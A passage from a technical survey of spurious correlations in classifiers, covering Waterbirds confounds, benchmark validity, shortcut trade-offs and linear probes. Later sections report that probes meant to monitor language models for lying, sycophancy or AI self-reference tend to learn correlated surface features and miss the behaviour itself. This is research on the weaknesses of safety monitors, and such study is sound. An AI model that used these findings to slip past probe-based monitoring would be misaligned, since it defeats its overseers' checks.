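The first two steps are claims about the data and the scores, and the third is an inference from them. The fourth is a judgement about the task, so a critic can reject it while accepting the other three.

### What else differs between the groups

Taken literally, the first step is false for Waterbirds, because each CUB test photograph appears only once, so even the two groups of waterbirds contain different birds. If birds were assigned to backgrounds at random, those in the two groups should be about equally hard to recognise, but the groups could still differ in other ways. Each possible cause of a low score would produce a different pattern in the four group accuracies.

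| Possible cause | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background serves as a clue | high | low | low | high |
| Model favours the commoner label | low | low | high | high |
| Forest hides birds, and "landbird" is the default | high | low | high | high |
| Some land species carry the label "waterbird" | lower | lower | high | high |
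| Some water scenes already contain waterbirds | high | high | lower | high |
| Cut-and-paste edges confuse the model | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| **2020 network** | **95%** | **60%** | **79%** | **99.6%** |

The network's accuracies fit the first row best, but the two low values are unequal, and other causes together could produce a similar pattern.

**Class imbalance** accounts for much of the inequality. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, list Waterbirds as having three problems at once: a spurious correlation, more landbirds than waterbirds, and more land scenes than water scenes. The training counts show how the first two combine. For a forest picture, the odds are 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1, that the bird is a landbird. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds overall, and a landbird is 19 times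 as likely as a waterbird to appear in a forest:

62 ≈ 3.3 × 19

For a water scene the two factors favour opposite labels, so the odds of a waterbird are only 19 / 3.3, or about 5.7 to 1. A classifier that followed these frequencies would need much clearer evidence to recognise a gull in a forest than a sparrow over a lake. Comparing groups with the same label controls for the difference in how common the labels are. The 2020 network's accuracy falls by 35 points for waterbirds and 21 for landbirds when the background changes from matching to mismatched, and a preference for "landbird" alone would not produce the drop for landbirds.

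**Harder images** are a bigger worry in ordinary photographs, where nobody assigned the backgrounds. The CounterAnimals dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP did 15.0 points worse in the uncommon surroundings. When they cut out each animal, enlarged it and put it on plain grey, the gap was still 8.5 points. They had picked the candidate cut-out that made the true label most probable, and a real classifier wouldn't have that label, but picking without it left a similar gap of 8.8 points. They conclude that the photographs in uncommon surroundings are probably just harder to classify.

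Waterbirds is less open to this objection because its makers chose the backgrounds, though leaves may still hide a bird better than open water does. A network that failed to detect the bird and guessed "landbird", the more common label, would do badly on waterbirds on land even if it didn't treat trees as evidence. But such a network should make few mistakes on landbirds over open water, and the 2020 network got 21% of those wrong.

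**Wrong labels and extra birds** also affect Waterbirds. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) corrected the labels of land species that had been labelled as waterbirds and removed pictures whose backgrounds already contained birds. A picture labelled "landbird" might have a gull in the distance, and a network that answered "waterbird" would then have recognised a bird, not a lake. After both corrections, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compared with the 60% from 2020.

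Most of that 20-point difference probably comes from something other than the mislabelling. The three mislabelled species make up about 7% of the waterbirds, so even if the network got all of them wrong, they would lower the group's accuracy by only about seven points. The comparison also mixes two training procedures. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports 80.1% with standard training on a version of Waterbirds that still had all its images. A proper control would train the same network in the same way on the original and the corrected data.

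Some images in CUB are labeled with the wrong species. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of how networks tell similar categories apart, used a corrected version that leaves out 119 images whose true species is not among CUB's 200. Many of the labeling errors should be harmless in Waterbirds, since confusing two kinds of gull does not change the label "waterbird".

**Cut-and-paste artefacts** can lower accuracy, so measuring the background's effect requires a control that keeps the pasting and changes only whether the background matches the object. *Noise or Signal* (2020) provides one for ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. Its Mixed-Same test set pastes each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, while Mixed-Rand uses a background from a random class. Both contain pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy between them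 measures the effect of the background's class. For a ResNet50, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.8% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. The background's class therefore accounts for 14.2 points of the 20.7-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand, and the other 6.5 points are lost even with a background of the right class. In Waterbirds, all four groups consist of pasted images, so the artefacts should lower all four accuracies by similar amounts.

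The last alternative explanation for a low worst-group score is **too few examples**. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, but a network that ignored the background could learn to recognize them from all 1,113 waterbirds. Scarcity matters on its own only if the birds in the rare group look different. To separate the effect of scarcity from that of the correlation, a researcher can keep the rare group at its original size and shrink all the other groups to match.

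In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues report results from this kind of training on UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars. Each picture has a car in the centre, a city or country scene behind it and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, on the right. The scene and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, so only about ten images of each type of car match neither. On test images that match neither, models trained in the standard way were 28.4% accurate. Models trained on equal-sized groups, which meant discarding about 99% of the data, were 64.8% accurate. They had seen no more examples from the rare group, so most of the poor performance came from the correlation.

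### The same training with a different stopping point

The second step of the argument, that the model does worse on examples that go against the correlation, describes one network at one point in its training. The researcher's choice of that point can change the score more than many training methods do. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within ranges they had selected carefully.

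Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the stopping rule separately. For six datasets, they compared several rules that need no group labels with an ideal rule that always finds the point in training where worst-group accuracy is highest. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy were lost compared with the ideal rule. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

| Stop training at the highest... | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
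|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Stopping at the highest overall accuracy thus lowers worst-group accuracy by 15 points on average, apart from any effect of the training method. The worst-class rule is a simple remedy. Across all the methods tested, using it instead of group labels in the validation set lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average. Earlier work found losses of over 20 points without group labels in the validation set, but that work selected models by average accuracy.

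On Waterbirds, even choosing a model by its worst-class validation accuracy gets some help from group labels, because the validation set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. If the validation set had the same mix as the training set, waterbirds on land would be only 5% of their class and would hardly affect its accuracy.

A low worst-group score is stronger evidence against a training method when the researchers chose the model by its worst-group validation accuracy, because the score was low even though the selection favored the worst group. If they chose the model by overall accuracy, a low score may mean only that training stopped at a bad point. But that score can better predict the results a practitioner would get without group labels.

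### Swapping the background behind the same bird

Group accuracies compare different birds. A more direct test of the third step, the inference to reliance, changes the background and keeps the bird. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define a classifier's reliance on a visual cue q in image x as

Δ(x) = z(x) − z(x without q)

where z is the network's score for the class it originally chose. On Waterbirds the cue is the background. They rebuild each picture with the same bird and a removed or replaced background, so differences between birds, wrong species names and class imbalance cannot explain a change in the score. The label need not change either. A background that moves the score without reversing the answer still counts, which a group accuracy would miss.

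Wang and Lu kept only pictures in which the cue had a large enough effect, so their study does not estimate how common such reliance is. They wanted to know where in the network the effect could be undone. In early layers, replacing the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture largely restored the cue-free score. In later layers it no longer did, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. A researcher who changes only the activations at the background's location in a late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the background has no effect.

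*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) ran a similar test by removing the entire background from 1,000 Waterbirds test images, without retraining the model.

| Input | Two matching groups | Two mismatched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 97.6%, 98.2% | 70.5%, 77.0% |
| Bird regions only | 88.7%, 89.3% | 78.1%, 84.1% |
| Background only | 90.6%, 97.3% | 30.3%, 34.5% |

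Without the background, accuracy rose in the mismatched groups and fell in the matching ones, as expected if the background had been biasing the output towards its usual label. The average gap between matching and mismatched groups shrank from 24 points to 8. The remaining gap may be due to imperfect cut-outs, since the "bird regions" were whatever parts of the picture the model's own processing had kept. The backgrounds may not be clean either, since a filled-in hole can still show the bird's outline. With no information about the bird, the model should score near 0% on mismatched backgrounds, but it scored 30% or more.

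Neither test fully rules out the possibility that some backgrounds make the bird harder to see. If moving a gull from the sea to a forest lowers its score, the network may be treating the trees as evidence, or the leaves may be hiding the gull. Training on balanced data separates the two explanations, because the leaves hide the bird just as well from a network trained without the correlation. In the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier, a network trained on uncorrelated backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on the usual test images, compared with 73.8% for one trained at the 95% correlation. The second network fell about 26 points short of perfect accuracy, and hidden birds can explain at most about eight of those points. Together with the results on grey backgrounds in the same study, this makes the third step secure for standard training on Waterbirds.

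### Benchmarks that disagree

Other datasets have had fewer controls, so their low scores may have other causes. One warning sign is that the training methods that do best on one benchmark can do badly on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues to calculate how well the methods' scores correlated between each pair of benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, had a negative correlation. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

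Worst-group accuracy varied across methods on both benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds (average 78.4%) and 5.8 points on NICO++ (average 37.8%). The disagreement is therefore not a result of all methods scoring about the same on one of the benchmarks.

The ranking on NICO++ is fragile, however. In Yang and colleagues' results for training without group labels, last-layer retraining scores highest on both Waterbirds and NICO++. The correlation between the two benchmarks across the 17 methods in that table is about +0.4, or −0.1 if last-layer retraining is left out. Several NICO++ scores also vary by around four points between runs, and others are exactly 33.3% or 25.0% in every run, as happens when the worst group has only a handful of images. There is solid evidence that a method that does well on Waterbirds may not do well elsewhere, but not that the ranking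 reverses.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria that a valid benchmark should meet:

- *ERM failure*: standard training does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*: different training methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. They use

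K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | standard model) ]

K compares two models with the same architecture, one of which weights each training image in inverse proportion to the size of its group. K is high when the reweighted model assigns much higher probability to the correct labels in the worst test group than the other model does. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA raised K, and adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered it.

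| Benchmark | Spread over groups, standard training | Spread over methods | K | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The last column is higher when a benchmark's agreement with the others drops faster as the difference between their K values grows. ImageNet-9 fails all three criteria and MultiNLI fails the third. The negative K for MultiNLI fits the 2020 result, in which upweighting the rare groups did slightly worse than standard training.

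Waterbirds does well in this comparison, partly because one of the other benchmarks, Citybirds, is nearly a copy of it. The team made Citybirds by putting the birds from Waterbirds in front of urban and rural scenes, and it has the same K, so the two benchmarks would be expected to rank methods alike.

NICO++ is the most useful example here. The best method reached only 37.8% in the worst group, far below standard training on Waterbirds, yet the benchmark's K is −0.47. A very low worst-group score can evidently occur where correcting for the correlation brings no benefit. This doesn't quite prove that the models ignore the context, because some combinations of class and context in NICO++ have no training images, and reweighting can't make up for missing groups.

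Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners calculate K for their own data, then use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This approach gave the best result on five of eight datasets, but the gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world, the score was 59.3% instead of 58.7%.

### Whether using the background is an error

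The controls so far support the claim that a standard classifier relies on the background. They cannot establish the fourth step, that it shouldn't rely on the background, because habitat is a useful clue in nature.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises by chance or from a shared cause, without a causal link between the two things. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examines how machine-learning papers use the term, starting with a close reading of 65 of them. Very few relied on a causal definition. That definition would also count some useful predictors as spurious. For example, tides and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. A model could predict one from the other quite well for centuries, even though neither causes the other.

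Bell and Wang found four other standards by which researchers call a correlation spurious, and these give different verdicts on Waterbirds.

| A model should use correlations that... | Verdict on the background in Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| are relevant to the task | error, if the task is to identify the species |
| hold in new data | error on the test set, often not in nature |
| a person would use | not an error, since birdwatchers use habitat |
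| do no social or ethical harm | not an error, since a mislabelled duck harms nobody |

Most benchmark builders have the first standard in mind. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, accept that forests are correlated with landbirds but want models not to depend on them, because forest is not part of what makes a bird a landbird. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, by contrast, cite decades of research showing that people use context to recognise objects, and doubt that removing the background from pictures is a sensible general remedy.

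In other applications, the four standards lead to the same conclusion. Bell and Wang describe a network for detecting pneumonia that learned to use a metal token that technicians place on patients during X-rays. The token's position differs between hospitals, and so does the rate of pneumonia. The token has nothing to do with lungs, the pattern may fail at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a missed case could kill someone.

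For Waterbirds, the second standard can be made exact. Let p be the share of birds that appear on their usual background, and keep the training proportion of waterbirds to landbirds. From its group accuracies, the 2020 network with standard training would score

98.5p + 74.6(1 − p) percent

The tuned group DRO network, which was at least 91.4% accurate in every group, would score about 93% whatever share p of the birds are in their usual habitat. The network that relies on the background would match it when p is roughly 0.8 and make fewer mistakes when p is higher. It would be ahead by about four points at p = 0.95, as in the training set, and behind by about seven at p = 0.5, as in the test set.

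The same drawback appears in precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. On forest pictures in the training proportions, 56 waterbirds to 3,498 landbirds, the standard network would find 34 of the waterbirds and mislabel about 14 landbirds, so roughly 70% of its "waterbird" answers would be right. The group DRO network would find at least 51 of the waterbirds, but its average accuracy implies that it would also mislabel 200 or more landbirds, so only about one in five of its "waterbird" answers would be right. That many false positives may be acceptable in a survey of stray seabirds in woodland, but probably not in an automatic bird log.

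Defenders of the benchmark can reply that Waterbirds is a stipulated task. Its designers assigned the backgrounds and decided that only the species counts, so a model that gets the species wrong has made an error within the test. This is a good defence of the benchmark as an instrument, since measuring reliance on the background requires a known answer. But it does not justify the same verdict on a model in use. For that, the fourth step needs a further premise about where the model will work or which mistakes matter most.

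### When one shortcut replaces another

A high worst-group score on Waterbirds doesn't directly show whether a model relies on shortcuts other than the background, because the four groups track only that one. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to find out what happens to a second shortcut. Its two types of car, two types of scene and two types of object make eight groups, which are equally common in the test set. The team took the average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, and measured how far accuracy fell below it when only the scene was unusual for the car, when only the object was, and when both were.

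| Training method | Attribute with training labels | Unusual scene | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | scene | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | scene and object | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With standard training, the drops with only one cue unusual add up to 26.5 points, but the drop with both unusual is 69.2 points. A linear score would produce this pattern if the car outweighed either the scene or the object alone, but not both together. Testing either cue alone would therefore make the network look much safer than it is.

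Group DRO with scene labels reduced the accuracy drop for unusual scenes to 4.2 points but more than doubled the drop for unusual objects. Balancing the groups by scene makes the scene useless for predicting the car, but the object still matches the car in 95% of cases, so the network learns to rely on the object more. With object labels instead, the network relied more on the scene. Only labels for both cues reduced both drops, and they also lowered average accuracy from 97.6% to 91.6%.

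Methods that guess the groups from an early network's mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, the standard network's answers agreed with the scene on 82.6% of the validation images. After two passes, agreement with the scene had fallen to 71.2%, and agreement with the object had risen from about 61% to about 71%. The early network's mistakes therefore mainly reflect one cue or the other, depending on when training stops. Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues' method, which repeats misclassified images, increased reliance on the object when its first network trained for one pass and on the scene when that network trained for two.

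Li and colleagues had some success with a method that artificially changes each cue in the training images and fits a separate last layer for each kind of change. Its drops were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But the researcher has to know in advance which cues to change.

A similar trade could go unnoticed on Waterbirds. Its test set breaks the link between bird and background, but the training and test birds come from the same collection of photographs, CUB, so any other regularity in those photographs holds in both sets. If most of the waterbirds in CUB were white, for example, a network that classified birds by colour could do well in all four groups and then fail on a collection with many dark cormorants. A researcher would need to sort the test birds by colour to notice the reliance on colour.

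In a real case from ImageNet, Li and colleagues noticed that many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but no validation pictures of cartons do. Ordinary validation therefore could not reveal whether networks used the watermark. When the team added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

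Păduraru and colleagues look for such hidden cues without waiting for the model to make mistakes. They initialise a linear classifier on CLIP's activations with the embeddings of the class names, train it, and check which unrelated concepts its weights have moved towards. For "fire truck", one of these was firemen. They then used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". Some drop is reasonable because the second prompt includes two subjects, but "fire truck" is the wrong label for either of them.

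## Testing linear probes on withheld combinations

A refitted last layer can predict the type of bird from an image classifier's activations. Researchers can fit the same kind of layer, called a *linear probe*, to predict almost any other property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a horse or whether a language model's answer is false. The frozen network that produces the activations is called the *subject model*. When people choose training examples with and without a concept, the two groups usually differ in other ways too. A probe for lies can therefore fail as a bird classifier does, by learning something that merely accompanies lies in its training set.

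### Training a probe

To build a probe for horses, a researcher

1. collects pictures with horses and pictures without,
2. runs the subject model on each and records the activations h at one layer,
3. finds weights w and an offset b for which the score s(h) = w · h + b is above zero for horses and below zero otherwise,
4. measures accuracy on new pictures from the same source.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. In work on image models, this direction is called a *concept activation vector*. If the probe detects horses, moving an activation in this direction should make it represent "horse" more strongly.

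There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights to minimise the loss, as in standard training. The difference-of-means method sets w to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages.

Step 3 is often too easy. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. Each probe had far more activations to use than training pictures, and logistic regression separated the training pictures perfectly for every object. Many other directions would have separated them too. Step 4, like any ordinary validation set, removes directions that fit the training pictures by accident, but not directions that follow a correlated attribute.

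### Two scores with the same ranking

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a minimal example. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let N do the same for another attribute. One probe outputs T. A second outputs T + aN, where a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.6, the scores are:

| | T | T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and attribute | 1 | 1.6 |
| Concept only | 1 | 1.0 |
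| Attribute only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The second score is at least 1 for every example with the concept and at most a for every example without it. Both probes therefore rank all positives above all negatives. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Both probes have an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

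Balancing the test set would not distinguish the two probes, because both rank examples perfectly in any mix of the four groups. Both have an AUROC of 1 even on the two mismatched groups alone. Accuracy at a fixed threshold might reveal the difference, depending on the threshold. The second probe is wrong on "attribute only" at a threshold of 0.5 but right on every group at 0.8. The sure way to tell the probes apart is to change N while holding T fixed and check whether the score changes.

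### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built misaligned vectors to test their accuracy. They first trained an ordinary probe for, say, horses on the activations of a ResNet50, and ran it on pictures without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. A second probe learned to separate these false positives from other pictures without horses, so it never trained on a picture of a horse. They then tested both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contained horses.

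The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy across the 148 objects and the false-positive probes averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for the same object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The vectors for sinks and toilets, which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

The 74% result is good evidence that a probe can appear to work fairly well without any examples of its concept. It is weaker evidence for the study's interpretation that ordinary probes mostly detect background. The second probe's training pictures were chosen for their high scores on the first probe, so the two directions would be similar even if the first probe's direction captured horses perfectly and the false positives were just noise along it. Some of the false positives may also be cows, which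 share real features with horses.

The study's pictures are more direct evidence. The images that most strongly activated the car vector showed roads, vegetation and buildings along with cars. The building vector often depended on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky. Vectors that had to match an outline of the object picked up less of the background.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes on two small language models had near-perfect accuracy on their own concepts and chance accuracy on all the others. But a probe can have chance accuracy on another concept even if that concept slightly affects its scores. In Klein's example with a = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the second probe is right about N exactly half the time in a balanced test, although N changes every score.

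### A wider margin from the wrong feature

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a correlated attribute even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof applies to the *max-margin* classifier, which places the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution when the data are separable.

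To see why, suppose one activation carries the concept and another carries an attribute. Among examples with the concept, the first activation is 1 for the hard ones and 3 for the easy ones. The attribute agrees with the concept in the hard examples and disagrees in the easy ones. Examples without the concept have the same values with the signs reversed.

| Example with the concept | Concept | Attribute | Distance from the line, concept only | Distance, equal weights |
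|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | +1 | 1 | (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41 |
| Easy | 3 | −1 | 3 | (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the concept classifies every training example correctly with a margin of 1. Weighting the concept and the attribute equally also classifies them all correctly and widens the margin to 1.41, so the max-margin probe uses equal weights. A new hard example in which the attribute disagrees with the concept would then score (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, which doesn't determine a class, though the concept's activation alone identifies the example correctly.

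All four groups appear in this training set, but the probe still goes wrong because of a correlation among the few examples nearest the line. A roughly balanced dataset may therefore not be enough if its hardest examples are skewed. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a probe's direction mixes a concept with something useful, using the probe to delete that concept from a network damages both.

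### A tournament of 37 text features

None of this predicts which of two correlated features a probe will follow. A 2026 study of *feature strength* tested this on a large scale. An automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did part of the work. The study used 37 features of text, each with two values. Some were mechanical, such as capital letters or leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Others concerned style, structure or content, including whether a passage asserts something false.

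The design is the text counterpart of 100% Waterbirds. For the pair language and code, the training set contains only Spanish passages with code and English passages without code. The withheld groups are Spanish passages without code and English passages with code. The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs this way, and they ran each pair in both orientations, so the Spanish training passages had code in one run and no code in the other. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and a second model checked that each passage had the intended values.

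The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The team compared linear probes on the model's activations, averaged over the passage, with *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the whole model to output the right label.

#### The strength score

Let L(x) be the log-odds that the classifier assigns to the Spanish-code class for passage x. A classifier that follows language has a high L for Spanish prose and a low L for English code, and one that follows code does the opposite. The study's measure of the contest averages the two withheld groups:

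D(language, code) = ½ · [ L(Spanish prose) − L(English code) ]

A positive D means that language had the stronger influence. A general bias toward one class raises both terms equally, so it cancels out. D is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The study then gives every feature a single number S, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B)

for all pairs at once. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result. To check the ratings, the team refitted them with one pair left out and predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning. If A beat B and B beat C, then A also beat C in 99.7% of triplets for probes and 98.4% for fine-tuning. The winner thus depends mostly on how strong each feature is by itself, with little left over for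 the particular pairing.

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom in every layer the team probed. This is a problem for safety monitoring, because a probe trained to detect a weak concept tends to learn almost any other feature that accompanies it in the training data instead. If every example of sycophancy a team can find involves a user seeking validation, the probe may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else.

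"Lying" here means that a passage contains at least one clearly false claim, not that the subject model is deceiving anyone. A single false claim might barely affect activations averaged over a whole passage, so the researchers also tried passages in which every sentence was false. One claimed that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. A classifier trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths still sorted new passages by tone. Intensifying each feature that could be made more intense moved the probes by only 0.22 nats on average, compared with 3.7 nats for fine-tuned models, and changed the winner of one contest in 663.

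#### Naming the intended feature

A person told to sort two piles of passages by whether they contain code would have no trouble with the Spanish ones. The researchers gave models a similar instruction by putting a description of the intended feature before the passage. This moved fine-tuned models towards that feature in a large majority of cases, though some features that were already strong became weaker. The description worked even for lying when the researchers used a 27-billion-parameter model.

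Probes averaged over the passage hardly responded to the instruction. The model could use the instruction while processing the passage, but its activations for the passage barely changed. The instruction affects the model's answer, which comes after the activations that a probe on the passage reads.

#### How far to trust the study

People designed the experiments, but AI carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The authors think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and estimate about an 80% chance that the overall story is right. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked.

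The ranking of features for probes was almost identical in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 on a sample of 100 pairs, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen3-1.7B. This agreement doesn't address the paper's main concern, since every model read passages from the same pipeline. If Claude Haiku writes falsehoods in a recognisable style, for example, the score for lying partly measures that style. Simple algebra also predicts the probe results, which gives them support independent of the data.

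### Why the larger activation difference wins

Let m be the average activation over all four groups. Let d_A be the change in average activation when feature A switches on, and d_B the same for B. If the two changes simply add up, the group averages are

- A and B: m + (d_A + d_B)/2
- neither: m − (d_A + d_B)/2
- A only: m + (d_A − d_B)/2
- B only: m − (d_A − d_B)/2

A difference-of-means probe trained on the first two groups has the direction

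w = d_A + d_B

and its threshold at m. The average score of the withheld group "A only" is therefore

(d_A + d_B) · (d_A − d_B)/2 = (|d_A|² − d_A·d_B + d_B·d_A − |d_B|²)/2 = (|d_A|² − |d_B|²)/2

The two middle terms cancel, so the score depends only on the lengths of the features and not on the angle between them. If d_A has length 3 and d_B has length 2, "A only" scores (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5 and "B only" scores −2.5, so the probe classifies both withheld groups by A. The score of 2.5 is also the difference between |d_A|²/2 = 4.5 and |d_B|²/2 = 2, each of which depends on only one feature. The strength score has the same form.

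Single passages scatter around these averages. Suppose the two features are at right angles and the activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The scores then have a standard deviation of |w| = √13 = 3.6, and the accuracies for a researcher who wants the probe to read B are:

| Probe | Matched groups | Withheld groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the two matched groups | 96% | 24% |
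| Balanced reference, trained on all four groups equally | 84% | 84% |

The first probe would look better in an ordinary test, although the balanced reference shows that a probe can predict B from the activations with 84% accuracy in every group.

The derivation is exact for the difference of means and approximate for the study's method, logistic regression with a strong penalty. As the derivation predicts, a probe's preference for a feature closely followed the length of the activation difference, even for unusual features such as a planted random string. The fit was looser for fine-tuning, which changes the activations themselves.

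#### Making all directions equally large

The penalty on an ordinary probe's weights also makes it favour large differences. If activations vary three times as much in one direction as in another, a third of the weight in that direction has the same effect on the score, so the penalty on squared weights is a ninth as large. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that max-margin probes have the same bias. It proposes *whitening*, which rescales the activations before they reach the probe so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.

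On Waterbirds, whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without using any background labels. On MultiNLI it made no clear difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a large, simple feature there, and that the task may require them. Whitening works if the unwanted attribute affects the activations more than the wanted one does. That was true on Waterbirds, and the tournament suggests that it is often true for safety concepts, but it isn't guaranteed. The Waterbirds training set also still contained its 240 exceptions. With only the two matched groups, the algebra above applies to whitened activations too, and the probe relies more on whichever feature is larger relative to the ordinary variation around it.

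### Adding a third group

The feature-strength study also trained on three groups and withheld the fourth. The third group's labels followed the weaker feature, which represented the intended concept. As with Waterbirds, training on three groups rules out the simple shortcut, but more than one rule still fits the training data.

Adding the third group moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats. This was enough to recover the fourth group in 69% of cases. Recovery failed systematically when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. The third group hardly helped against leetspeak.

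The difference-of-means probe shows how a large gap can defeat the third group. Take A as the shortcut and B as the intended concept, at right angles, and add "B only" to the training set as a positive group of the same size as the other two. The direction becomes d_B + d_A/2, so the shortcut loses half its weight. The threshold moves as well, and the withheld group "A only", which should now score below zero, gets

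(3/8) · |d_A|² − (1/2) · |d_B|²

With lengths 3 and 2 this is 3.4 − 2 = 1.4, which is lower than the earlier 2.5, but the average example is still misclassified. With lengths 2.2 and 2 it is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the average example is classified correctly. A third group can therefore correct the error when the concept is slightly weaker than its shortcut, but not when it is much weaker.

The team also tried adding a few examples from both withheld groups to the training set. The number of added examples mattered, not their share of the set. Someone building a probe may gain more from a fixed number of well-chosen exceptions than from a smaller dataset with better proportions.

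### Equally accurate probes that differ in sensitivity

Klein tested the T + aN problem on real probes. The study covers four combinations of label and attribute in English text:

- whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, with opinion of the food as the attribute;
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the attribute;
- whether a product review is negative, with negation words as the attribute;
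- whether a product review is negative, with first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the attribute.

The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two mid-sized language models. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes that differed in layer, fitting method and penalty. In the most skewed training sets, the attribute matched the label in 90% of examples, so the mismatched groups were rare but not withheld.

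The main measure uses edits that change only the attribute, for example "doesn't work" to "fails":

sensitivity = (average change in score when only the attribute changes) / (average gap in score between the two labels)

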